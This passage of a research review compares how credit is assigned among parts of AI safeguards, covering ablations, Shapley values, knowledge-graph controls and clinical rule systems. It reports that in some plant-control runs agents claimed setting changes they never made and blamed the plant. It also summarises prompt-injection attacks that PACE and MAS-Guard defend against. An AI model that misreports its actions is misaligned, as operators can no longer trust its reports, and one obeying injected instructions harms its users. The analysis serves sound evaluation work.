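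It is also unclear what the researchers took out when they removed "graph validation". G-SPEC uses the graph in three ways: the model reads part of it before planning, the gate looks up names in it, and the SHACL rules test it. If the model also lost the part of the graph it reads, some of the damage came from missing information rather than missing enforcement. This would help explain why TSLAM-4B with the rules but no graph repaired fewer faults than plain GPT-4. Another possible explanation is that TSLAM-4B is a weaker planner than GPT-4. In that case, using it may have made the system less safe, and its 8% share of the credit would have the wrong sign. Running TSLAM-4B alone, with and without the graph in its prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

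The smaller differences mean little. The violation rate is 2.3% without the rules and 2.1% without the model, a difference of one run in 500.

### When parts overlap or need each other

Even with clean results, removing one part at a time cannot divide the credit if the parts overlap. Suppose a hospital's assistant proposes 100 orders, ten of which conflict with a patient's allergy. The hospital has two filters, a gate on the assistant's tool calls and an allergy check in the pharmacy's computer, and each would catch all ten. Removing either filter alone lets no harmful order through, so this kind of ablation gives neither filter any credit, even though removing both lets all ten through.

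The opposite error occurs when parts need each other. Suppose the hospital has only the gate, whose rule compares the drug's group with the patient's allergies, both stored in the graph. Removing the rule lets all ten harmful orders through, and so does removing the graph, because the rule then has nothing to compare. The ablation therefore credits the rule and the graph with preventing ten orders each, although there were only ten to prevent.

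G-SPEC's timings show this kind of dependence. Removing the graph saves 130 of the check's 142 milliseconds, and removing the rules saves 124. Together that makes 254 milliseconds, more than the whole check takes. Most of the time probably goes on testing the rules against the simulated graph, which requires both.

If none of the rules could run without the graph, the row without the graph would show TSLAM-4B alone, with violations in 7.8% of runs. Adding the graph would lower the rate to 2.3%, and adding the rules would lower it to zero. The graph would account for 5.5 of the 7.8 points, or 71%, which is close to the paper's claim. But the paper describes this version as still applying the policies, and its 12 milliseconds of checking suggest something was still running. Some rules, such as the 100-megabit limit on a slice, might need only the plan.

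*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides a clearer case of dependence, though it tested classification, not safety. A language model extracts facts from a text in a fixed format, and rules written for an ontology classify the text from those facts. When the model did the classifying instead of the rules, F1 fell by 9.7 points to 70.1%. Plain prompting with a few examples scored 75.2%, about 4.6 points below the complete system. Compared with that prompting, extracting facts lowered F1 when the model reasoned over them and raised it when the rules did. The drop from removing the rules was therefore about twice the complete system's gain over plain prompting.

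### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value divides credit among parts in a way that allows for overlap and dependence between them. It comes from game theory. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the only fair rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Researchers calculate it by adding the parts one at a time, recording how much each one improves the result, and averaging over every possible order.

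Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of AI agents. For a system with n parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of parts that does not include i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the system's performance with only those parts. The last bracket is the improvement from adding i to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The symbol Σ means adding the terms for every possible S.

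For its airline tasks, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports the four results needed to divide the credit between two parts: with neither, with each alone, and with both. One part is the enforced rules, which are ordinary code and use no graph. The other is the better model, GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o. Together they lower the violation rate from 52% to 0%.

| Order of adding the parts | Points credited to the rules | Points credited to the better model |
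|---|---|---|
| Rules, then model | 52 (from 52% to 0%) | 0 (from 0% to 0%) |
| Model, then rules | 20 (from 20% to 0%) | 32 (from 52% to 20%) |
| Average | 36 | 16 |

The rules account for 36 of the 52 points, or 69%, and the better model accounts for 16. An ablation like G-SPEC's would have credited only the rules, because switching back to GPT-4o with the rules still on leaves the rate at zero.

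This split favours the rules because the violation rate with enforcement on is zero by construction. If a is the old model's violation rate without enforcement and b is the new model's, the rules are credited with (a + b)/2 and the new model with (a − b)/2. The rules therefore get at least half the credit, even if the new model never breaks a rule.

The inputs are also uncertain. The researchers could not classify 10% of GPT-5's runs, and if all of those broke a rule, the split would be 41 to 11. Sampling error matters about as much. The 20% rate is only ten of 50 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

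The better model accounts for most of the improvement in the agent's usefulness, unlike the improvement in compliance on the same 50 tasks, which came mostly from the rules. Task completion rose 34 points, from 36% with GPT-4o and no enforcement to 70% with GPT-5 and enforcement. Enforcing the rules added 12 points with GPT-4o and 2 with GPT-5, though neither gain was statistically significant. The rules' share is the average of those gains, 7 points, which leaves 27 for the better model.

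A Shapley value also doesn't show why the credit is split as it is. In both hospital examples, each part gets credit for blocking five of the ten harmful orders. But the hospital could switch off one of the two redundant filters without immediate harm, whereas removing either the rule or the graph would let every harmful order through. Anyone deciding which parts to keep needs the result for each combination as well as the Shapley values.

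### Eight conditions for three parts

Each part can be on or off, so two parts have four combinations and three have eight. An experiment that tests every combination is called a full factorial design. G-SPEC's ablation covers four of its eight combinations, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 baseline supplies a fifth:

| Model | Graph validation | SHACL rules | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Off | Off | 2.1% |
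| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | On | Off | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Off | On | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | On | On | 2.1%, apparently repeated from the baseline |
| TSLAM-4B | Off | Off | Not reported |
| TSLAM-4B | On | Off | 2.3% |
| TSLAM-4B | Off | On | 7.8% |
| TSLAM-4B | On | On | 0.0% |

With three results missing and one doubtful, nobody can calculate Shapley values for G-SPEC.

The number of runs doubles with each added part. Yang and colleagues needed 16 combinations for four modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, such as planning and memory, on question answering and arithmetic. With a small model, planning had a negative Shapley value on both tasks, so it lowered performance on average. An agent with only tool use also answered questions better than one with all five components. These differences almost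 disappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, so a division of credit may not carry over from one model to another.

Researchers can save runs by testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four additions to a coding agent. This design can estimate each part's average effect, but it cannot fully separate the effects that parts have in combination.

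Work on rule-based systems often uses simpler designs. *ToolFence* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against what the user authorised. It removes one component at a time and finds a single component critical to security. A component that only backed up another would look unimportant in this test. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) adds components in a fixed order. Translating the entry criteria for clinical trials into formal logic brought only a small gain, and adding a program that reasons over the logic brought a large one. But that program can't run without the translation, so the translation deserves part of the credit for the second gain.

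### Two safeguards tested in every combination

Two papers from October 2026 each report results for all eight combinations of parts in a three-part safeguard. Neither safeguard has a knowledge graph of facts about the world, although one builds a graph of what happens during each run.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-part gate against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The path check builds a graph that records where the values in each tool call came from, then tries to cut any path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action. The rule check works out what the user's request authorises and checks each call's effects against it. Fixed code performs both checks. The third part, boundary adaptation, operates at the point of execution and mainly reduces needless refusals.

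The researchers ran all eight versions on the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, with Qwen-3.8-27B as the agent's model. The table gives the results for AgentDojo and PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants that includes attacks on their memory.

| Parts switched on | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, PASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
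| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Rule check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Path and rule checks | 0.0% | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| Path check and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| Rule check and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the path check and the rule check are redundant, like the hospital's filters. Removing any one part from the full system leaves attacks at zero, so each part would get zero credit if judged by single removals, even though the full system prevented every attack. The Shapley values are 18.0 points for the path check, 18.0 for the rule check and 1.4 for boundary adaptation.

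This equal credit overstates the value of the path check, which stopped attacks by stopping most of the agent's work. With only that check on, the agent completed 13.6% of its tasks. Turning on the rule check as well raises completion to about 65%, because it can restore calls that the path check blocked. The Shapley values for task completion are −31.2 points for the path check, 20.6 for the rule check and 0.9 for boundary adaptation. But the large negative value comes from versions that nobody would want to use. If a developer already has the other two parts, adding the path check makes no difference to attacks on AgentDojo and raises completion by one point.

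The difference between the two checks is clearer on PASB, where the rule check accounts for 39.1 of the 41.4 points and the path check for 3.8. Boundary adaptation gets −1.5 because attacks rose when the researchers added it to the path check alone. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the rule check provides most of the security. But they ran each version once, with only 58 cases from PASB, and they claim no statistical significance for the differences. The rule check also includes the mechanism for restoring blocked calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules themselves.

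In Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, fixed rules earned almost nothing. MAS-Guard protects systems made of one or more agents. One part uses a language model to inspect what enters and leaves each agent. Another uses fixed code to check which agents may communicate, the format of their messages and the capabilities they may use. The last part has a language model judge whether the content of a message suits the agent's role. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model, the overall rate of successful attacks on six benchmarks was:

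| Parts switched on | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Agent inspection | 7.8% |
| Fixed checks | 26.4% |
| Content judgement | 21.7% |
| Agent inspection and fixed checks | 7.7% |
| Agent inspection and content judgement | 5.1% |
| Fixed checks and content judgement | 22.0% |
| All three | 4.8% |

Agent inspection accounts for about 18 of the 22.3 points gained, content judgement for 4 and the fixed checks for 0.3, which is within the margin of error. The contrast with PACE probably comes from what each system's checks cover. PACE's rules compare an action with what the user authorised, and many of these attacks try to get around that authorisation. MAS-Guard's fixed checks can't detect a malicious instruction that travels along a permitted route in the correct format.

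MAS-Guard's shares of the credit also depend on the mix of attacks. About a third of the attack cases come from OverThink, a benchmark in which planted text makes a model waste computation on needless reasoning. Agent inspection stopped all of these attacks, which raised its overall share. On ACIArena, where malicious instructions spread from one agent to another, the full system lowered the attack success rate by 13 percentage points. Content judgement accounts for 11.6 of those points, the fixed checks for 1.3, and agent inspection, which had the largest share overall, for 0.1.

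## Giving the model the same facts in another form, or an altered graph

Removing a knowledge graph from a system removes both its facts and their graph structure, so this ablation cannot show which of the two the model was using. To separate them, some researchers use a content-matched control, which gives the model the same facts in another form, usually prose. Others still give the model a graph, but shuffle its links, cut it down or replace it with an unrelated one.

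For Ana's order, the versions might look like this:

| Version | What the model reads | What a comparison with the real graph tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real graph | Ana, allergic to, penicillins; amoxicillin, member of, penicillins | – |
| Same facts in prose | "Ana is allergic to penicillins, a group that includes amoxicillin." | Whether the graph form helps |
| Random graph | Ben, allergic to, latex; ibuprofen, member of, anti-inflammatories | Whether relevant facts help more than any extra text |
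| Shuffled graph | Ana, member of, penicillins; amoxicillin, allergic to, penicillins | Whether the right links help |
| Cut-down graph | Ana, allergic to, penicillins | Whether the model needed the missing fact |

A language model might refuse to order amoxicillin even after reading the shuffled version, because the words "Ana", "allergic" and "penicillins" are close together and it has already learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. A gate would follow the shuffled links, find no conflict and allow the order. These designs are therefore most useful for graphs that a model reads as a reference.

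### Plain text against a structured ontology

Tuan and Sanyal made a content-matched comparison on FAOS, their business platform. They wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries, which asked an agent to use industry terms, interpret business figures, cite regulations or answer from the viewpoint of a particular job. Each task ran three times under each of four conditions with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B), which makes 1,800 runs. The conditions were:

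- No added context.
- Plain text, consisting of eight paragraphs per industry from the documents behind the ontology, or about 2,000 tokens.
- The structured ontology, with headings, typed properties and ranges for each figure, at 2,800 to 3,200 tokens.
- The structured ontology plus a quality judge, which scored each finished answer and flagged poor ones but did not change them.

Claude Sonnet 4 also scored all the answers, from 0 to 1, on terminology, figures, regulatory compliance and consistency with the job role. With Claude as the agent, the average scores were:

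| Industry | No added context | Plain text | Structured ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

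Both kinds of context helped a great deal. Plain text had the highest average, but it did not differ significantly from the structured ontology on any of the four measures. The quality judge changed nothing, so the agent worked under the same conditions in the last two columns. Their averages still differ by 0.03 overall and by 0.08 in financial technology, which gives a sense of how much scores vary by chance. The gap of 0.06 between plain text and the ontology is not much larger than the overall difference of 0.03.

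All three models scored significantly higher on figures and role consistency with the ontology than with no context. The results for regulatory compliance were weaker. With Claude, the four conditions differed as a group (p = 0.003), but the direct comparison between the ontology and no context was not significant (p = 0.32). That comparison was significant with Qwen (p = 0.019) but not with Gemma (p = 0.083). Tuan and Sanyal attribute the weaker results to the models having already learned much of the regulations in training, since these are public documents. The compliance score also depends only on whether an answer cites the right regulations, so an answer that advises breaking them could still score well.

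In twelve comparisons (four measures for each of three models), the ontology significantly outscored plain text only on role consistency with Gemma (p = 0.006). Tuan and Sanyal corrected for the number of comparisons within each measure and model. Also correcting for all twelve would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

The ontology text was 40–60% longer than the plain text, which may have left some facts out. On an insurance task about how long underwriting takes, the agent scored 0.07 with no context, 0.69 with the ontology and zero with plain text, so the eight paragraphs of plain text probably did not include the figure. However, those paragraphs were unusually tidy, and an ordinary document search would return messier text. Tuan and Sanyal have not yet compared contexts of equal length.

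The gains over no context should also be read with some caution. The answer key came from the same ontology, so a model without context had to guess FAOS's own benchmarks and approval rules. The judge was the same model as one of the agents, and Tuan and Sanyal had not compared its scores with those of human experts. They cite research in which model judges agreed with experts on only 64–68% of expert tasks. They estimate that disagreement at that level would reduce the gain on figures from 0.37 to 0.24, which is still large. Tuan also developed the platform.

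Despite these results, Tuan and Sanyal argue for ontologies on other grounds. Programs can check an answer against an ontology but not against loose paragraphs, and staff can add a job role without rewriting the rest. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns how well a model processes the text. Their claim that flat documents cannot express approval chains is less convincing, since a sentence can state that a manager must approve a loan. A program cannot enforce a rule written in prose, but FAOS does not yet include the check on finished answers that would use this advantage of ontologies.

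### What the model already knows

Added knowledge helps most where a model's parametric knowledge is weak, which Tuan and Sanyal call the inverse parametric knowledge effect. With Claude, the ontology raised scores by an average of 0.29 in the two Vietnamese industries and 0.12 in the other three. All the questions were in English, so the difference reflects knowledge of Vietnamese regulations and business practice rather than the language. The ontology also helped Qwen significantly more than Claude.

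The doubling in Vietnamese industries is partly a result of the ontology's format. Plain text raised scores by 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries and by 0.21 in the others, only about a third more. The Vietnamese scores also started lower and had more room to rise. The effect is probably real, but smaller than it appears from the ontology figures alone.

On some well-known topics, the ontology lowered the scores:

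| Task | No added context | Plain text | Structured ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of PCI-DSS, a security standard for payment cards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Combined ratio, an insurer's costs and claims as a share of premiums | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persistency and lapse, the shares of insurance policies that customers keep and drop | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

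Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaces what the model would otherwise recall from training. But plain text from the same source did no harm on any of these tasks and improved two of them. The problem therefore seems to be the ontology's layout, length or selection of facts, not added knowledge in itself. Much of the PCI-DSS drop may be chance, since the agent scored 0.89 with the same kind of context in the last column, but the two insurance drops are more consistent.

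Tuan and Sanyal recommend adding only what the model is unlikely to know. For Ana, the software could leave out amoxicillin's drug group and include her allergy, but a gate would still need both facts.

### Knowledge about a single plant

Some facts are so local that no model could have learned them in training. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on such facts about an air-handling plant at their institute in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Their ontology uses 162 nodes and 217 links to describe this one plant, including its sensors, their known faults and lessons from past incidents. Software turns the descriptive part of the ontology into about 45,000 characters of prompt text.

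The agents did nine tasks based on the plant's records. Each task has a trap, a plausible mistake that an agent could make from the data. In one, the agent sees two unscheduled stops and may blame a fault, but the machine's automatic control caused them.

Agents that knew only the names and units of the measurements avoided the trap in 60.5% of trials. With the text from the ontology, they avoided it in 80.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks whose answers were in the text, where the rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In four other tasks, the agents avoided the trap every time even without the text. The last two tasks were about incidents whose lessons were not in the text, and the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. This is good evidence that the agents were using the information itself.

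All four models gained a similar amount in overall score, between 0.18 and 0.24, although the largest had about 80 times as many weights as the smallest. This fits the idea that gains depend on what information a model lacks, because a bigger model has no more information about this plant than a small one. The smallest model scored 0.74 with the text, higher than the largest model scored without it (0.67).

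Joo and Kim also supplied the knowledge in other forms:

| Form of the knowledge | Smallest model (Qwen3.5-9B) | Largest model (GLM-5.2) | Average of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.777 |
| The same text with its sentences shuffled | 0.666 | 0.848 | 0.685 |
| The whole ontology as JSON, a structured data format | 0.673 | 0.900 | 0.717 |
| Tools for querying the ontology | 0.407 | 0.911 | 0.638 |
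| The plant's documents behind a search tool | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.597 |

The shuffled text is the best-matched control because it contains the same sentences. It scored 0.09 lower on average, so order and grouping matter even without a graph in the prompt. JSON preserves the ontology's structure most directly, but it scored lower than ordinary text for every model except the largest. The JSON and query-tool versions also contained extra material, and Joo and Kim treat all these comparisons as descriptive.

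The query tools let an agent look up a node and follow its links. GLM-5.2 used them in every trial and did about as well as it did with the text. The smallest model used them in most trials but gave no answer in 13 of 27. EXAONE-4.5-33B used them in only two trials. The tools have one advantage for audits, because each query names the node the agent read.

Joo and Kim also gave agents the lesson of a past incident in one of three forms: a node in the ontology, which was included in the prompt as text; the original journal record, also in the prompt; or the same record in a journal the agents could search. On the two incidents whose lessons the ontology already held, agents scored 0.89 and 1.02 with the node and 0.92 and 1.02 with the record in the prompt. (Bonus points allow scores above 1.) With the searchable journal they scored 0.64 and 0.86, mainly because they seldom searched it. Rewriting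 the lesson for the ontology made almost no difference as long as the lesson was in the prompt.

The ontology can still be useful, because Joo and Kim picked the relevant record in advance, which nobody can do for a new problem. The plant's journal and documents run to about 1.5 million characters, while the ontology's entire text, including its 24 lessons and rules, takes up 45,000.

### Policy questions without a matched control

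*Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* did not include a control that gave the model the same facts in another form. Its 42 tasks concern the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tasks include giving definitions, reasoning in several steps, judging whether a piece of code complies with a clause, and finding links between the three documents.

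Five models answered every question with no context and with each of two graphs, and repeated the whole set five times. One graph had a fixed schema, with seven entity types and six relations taken from an existing ontology of AI risks. The other used labels that the model generated itself. A judge model scored the answers on a five-point scale, and scores for the two graphs differed by at most 0.12.

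All five models improved with a graph, but it is hard to tell why, because they also received the original policy passages. They apparently received extra instructions too, such as to begin compliance answers with "yes" or "no", and the program that scored these answers checked for those words at the start. The smallest model's score on compliance questions rose from 0.62 to 0.89 with the fixed-schema graph, and the graph, the passages and the instructions could each have contributed.

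On the harder questions, a model was meant to explore the graph with tools for up to seven steps. GPT-5-mini found 5.9 pieces of evidence per question on average, and with the graph that used its own labels, its score on multi-step questions rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Granite, which has 3 billion weights, found only 0.5 pieces per question. With the same kind of graph, its score fell from 0.51 to 0.47 on multi-step questions and from 0.87 to 0.71 on questions that span documents. Its score still rose on simple lookups, for which the software fetched the facts.

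The researchers' conclusion that exploring a graph harms weaker models rests mostly on Granite. A model with 20 billion weights also found only 0.5 pieces of evidence per question, yet its scores on both kinds of hard question rose. Each model built its own graphs, so a weak model had to explore a graph that a weak model had built. Giving Granite a graph built by GPT-5-mini would have helped to separate the effect of weak exploration from the effect of a poor graph.

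### Corrupted graphs in older models

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied question-answering systems that combined a network for text with a second network for a graph of common-sense facts. They trained each system on the real graph, then corrupted every link and tested the system again without further training.

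For one of these systems, the accuracy on two sets of questions was:

| Graph used in the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text network only) | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original graph | 66.8% | 56.9% |
| Relations swapped between links | 67.0% | 53.4% |
| All but ten links deleted | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| Implausible relations chosen by a program that learned to preserve accuracy | 67.3% | 55.2% |

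On OpenBookQA, deleting nearly the whole graph made no difference. Even when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, the system scored 64.8%, retaining more than half of the apparent gain from the graph. That part of the gain must have come from something other than the facts available at test time, perhaps from training with the extra network attached. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, simple corruptions eliminated the whole gain, and only the learned corruption preserved about half of it.

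Recommendation systems were also mostly insensitive to the type of link. Swapping all the relations in one film recommender's graph left its score at 97.5, compared with 91.3 for a system with no graph. Changing which things were linked lowered the score to 93.4.

The team also asked people to rate the paths that a system weighted most heavily when it answered correctly. Paths from the original graph scored only about 0.1 for relevance to the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such paths as explanations.

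These systems processed graphs with specially trained networks, whereas a current language model usually reads triples as text, so the results don't carry over directly. They do show that a system can keep a gain over "no graph" even when nearly everything in the graph is lost.

### Shuffled graphs and current language models

Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, ran similar tests on language models. They took 100 problems in battery science and built a graph of about 16 triples for each, covering what fails, a proposed remedy, how it works and the claimed result. Three models then proposed solutions when given the real graph, a random graph from another problem, a graph with its relation labels shuffled, or one of several other versions.

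The graphs contain much of the solution, so the scores mostly measure how much of it a model repeats. One score is the share of the things named in the graph that appear in the answer. Another looks for keywords that suggest each kind of relation, such as "because" or "via" for a mechanism. The differences between versions were:

| Model | Named things repeated, real graph minus random graph | Relation keywords, real graph minus shuffled graph |
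|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.290 | +0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.038 | +0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.008 | −0.080 |

Both differences are statistically significant for Gemini, and neither is for Llama. Mistral scored significantly higher with the shuffled graph, although Sourav and colleagues write that shuffling degraded its use of the graph.

The result for Gemini is evidence that structure can matter. Shuffling the graph moves its labels without removing any, so the program looked for the same keywords both times, and Gemini used fewer of them with the shuffled graph. But counting keywords doesn't test whether Gemini connected the right remedy to the right fault, and Gemini repeated a slightly higher share of the named things with the shuffled graph.

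The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. In this experiment, Mistral's answers included only about 0.5% of the terms in the real graph, compared with 64% in another experiment in the same paper, and the reason for the gap is unclear. If Mistral hardly used the graph, shuffling it could not have mattered much.

More worryingly, when the test was rerun on some of the problems, Llama repeated 86% of the things named in the real graph and 88% of those in a graph about a different problem. Mistral repeated 82% and 83%. A hospital assistant that behaved this way would repeat facts from the wrong patient's record as readily as facts from the right one.

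Cutting the graph in half did little harm to Llama's answers, and it hardly mattered how the remaining triples were chosen. The answers included 77% of the things named in the full graph when Llama was given eight triples chosen for relevance, and 80% when the eight were chosen at random. Such cuts can do little harm to battery graphs because several triples often point to the same idea. But Ana's allergy is a single triple, and if a random cut removes it, the rest of the graph may not reveal the danger.

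This test measures how much of a graph appears in a proposed battery design, so a dangerous design could score as well as a safe one.

Other recent experiments use networks of research papers or web pages, in which a model sorts each item into a category from its text and its links to others. They disagree about whether the links help:

- In *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026), accuracy on a network of papers was 74.8% with the correct links, 74.4% with neighbours shuffled within each sample and 74.4% with text alone. Neighbours from unrelated samples lowered it to 73.1%, so wrong links did more harm than right links did good.
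- *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) compared prompts with and without the link structure. With Llama 2 7B, leaving it out raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.0% on a network of papers and from 71.0% to 92.1% on a set of web pages.
- In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), shuffling the links significantly lowered accuracy for every method that used them. Methods in which the model queried the graph with tools or wrote code to analyse it coped better than a prompt with the neighbours pasted in.

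Links may help when they contain information the text doesn't and the model has a reliable way to follow them, which would reconcile these results. None of the three experiments tests this explanation directly.

### When fixed software follows the links

Shuffling the graph has a much clearer effect when software acts on it by a fixed procedure. Syed also shuffled the graph in his simulated world of keys and doors. The score below measures how quickly the agent learned, and it was 0.39 without a graph.

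| How the agent used the graph | Correct graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|
| A mask blocks actions that the graph marks as irrelevant | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| The graph provides extra reward for progress | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The shuffled graph had the same number of links, so the benefit came from linking the right things. To see why the mask did worse with bad graphs, Syed counted how often it blocked an essential action while an agent moved at random. The mask never did so with a correct graph, but with false facts it blocked 82% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door.

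Syed also tried a softer mask that discouraged actions instead of forbidding them. When the graph held only one of the three important facts, the success rate was 47% with the softer mask and 30% with the hard mask. With all three facts, the softer mask lowered the rate from 100% to 89%. It helped little when the facts were false.

The same trade-off would apply to a hospital's gate. If a doctor can override its warning, errors in the graph do less damage, but the gate also gives less protection when the graph is right.

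### Measures closer to harm

In his other experiment, Syed trained programs on the records of 16,912 intensive-care stays to choose treatments for sepsis, then estimated how well patients would survive under each program's choices. Adding a medical graph made no detectable difference. He did not test a shuffled version of the graph, and the graph had no links for two of the five clinical concepts the method relied on, so the result is weak evidence about graphs in general.

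Joo and Kim let their agents change settings on the real plant. Every command went through a fixed check written in ordinary code, which let the agents change one setting per run and limited how far and how fast it could move. The agents reached the target conditions in 12 of 14 runs. They succeeded equally often with the text and with the query tools.

The check rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen tried to change a setting that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step. Many of the fifteen were reasonable guesses, because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could change. Eleven of the fifteen were attempts to change the chilled-water temperature, and the plant knowledge given to the agents included a recommendation to adjust it together with the supply air. That knowledge may therefore have prompted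 some of the rejected commands. There were no live runs without it, so it is unclear whether it made the agents safer or more likely to attempt changes that weren't allowed.

In at least four of the runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it issued no commands, and blamed the plant when it noticed that the setting had not moved.

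## Evidence from medicine and from systems in use

Clinicians can judge qualities that automatic scores miss, such as whether an explanation would help them treat a patient. The 2023 proposal to put policy into knowledge graphs rested on one such judgment, taken from an experiment that tested something other than the proposal. Sheth and colleagues reported that expert satisfaction with a mental-health assistant reached 70%, compared with 47% for pipelines built on language models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

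### Where the 70% comes from

Sheth and colleagues cite Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2022), *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, which contains neither figure. Both figures appear in a later paper by an overlapping team, Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*. The system in the later paper labels Reddit posts for signs of depression or suicide risk and explains each label, but it doesn't talk to patients.

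The raters were experts who had helped build the dataset of posts. They found the system's explanations beneficial 70% of the time and the baseline's 47%. The baseline explanations came from small language models and consisted of highlighted words, with nothing to connect them to a diagnosis. A clinician would probably prefer a sentence marked "wish to be dead" to scattered highlights, even if both systems classified posts equally well.

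The team also had text-davinci-003, which was not the baseline, answer the same clinical questions and applied the rules to its answers. This system was the most accurate on both sets of posts, although this type of pipeline came second in Sheth and colleagues' account.

The rating wasn't blind either. The researchers told the experts that people had written the new system's explanations and that language models had written the others. They describe this as a control for bias, but it could easily have raised the new system's score. The 23-point gap is therefore weak evidence for the symbolic component.

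### Questionnaires as rules

The system takes its rules from two clinical questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, including sleep, appetite and low mood. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale has six main questions, which range from a wish to be dead to an aborted attempt. Such questionnaires look easy to turn into rules because clinicians already ask fixed questions and work out a result from the answers.

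Roy and colleagues' software treats each question as a condition. It converts the question and a piece of the post into vectors and measures how similar they are. A label applies if

S(post, Cⱼ) ≥ θⱼ for every condition Cⱼ that the label requires

S is the similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and θⱼ is a threshold learned from examples. The system uses strict rules with learned grounding. It has no knowledge graph, since it stores conditions but no facts about patients.

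Even a standard questionnaire can produce different rules. The two papers encode the Columbia scale differently:

| What the post shows | Label in the 2022 paper | Label in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| No wish to be dead | Indication | None |
| A wish to be dead, but no active suicidal thoughts | Ideation | Indication |
| A wish to be dead, active thoughts and some intent to act, but no specific plan | Behaviour or attempt | Ideation |

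The 2023 label is lower in every row. A service that alerted a clinician whenever the label was "behaviour" or higher would send an alert for the last post under the other version but not under the 2023 version. The 2023 rules require all six conditions for the label "attempt", so a post that describes an aborted attempt but no current plan gets "ideation" at most.

The depression rule errs the other way, because it labels a post as depressed if any one of the nine conditions holds. Trouble sleeping alone is enough. Clinicians normally add up how often a patient has had each problem over two weeks and compare the total with a cut-off.

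Grounding was harder still. To build the dataset, the team had software label 448 posts using a fixed similarity threshold, then asked three experts to correct the results. The experts edited 235 of them (52%). The team later reviewed the explanations that experts had not found beneficial and saw that the models often confused casual mentions with serious ones. In one post, for example, the writer used a phrase about suicide to describe boredom in class and mentioned a real clinical problem only much later.

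The 2022 paper tested six language models with and without the rules, which is a more useful comparison than the satisfaction scores. With the better of two similarity measures, accuracy was 4 to 17 percentage points higher with the rules. A second score, for how well each model separated the labels across all thresholds, rose by 0 to 10 points. But the version with rules also learned from extra annotations of which questions each post answered, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they had not ruled out the effect of additional data.

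Questionnaires can also guide what a model asks. In *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, Gaur and Sheth (2023) compare questions from a model guided by the PHQ-9 with those from an unguided model. They score each question by its similarity to the PHQ-9's questions, which favours the guided model. The comparison is an illustration, not a trial with patients.

### Assistants that look up medical facts

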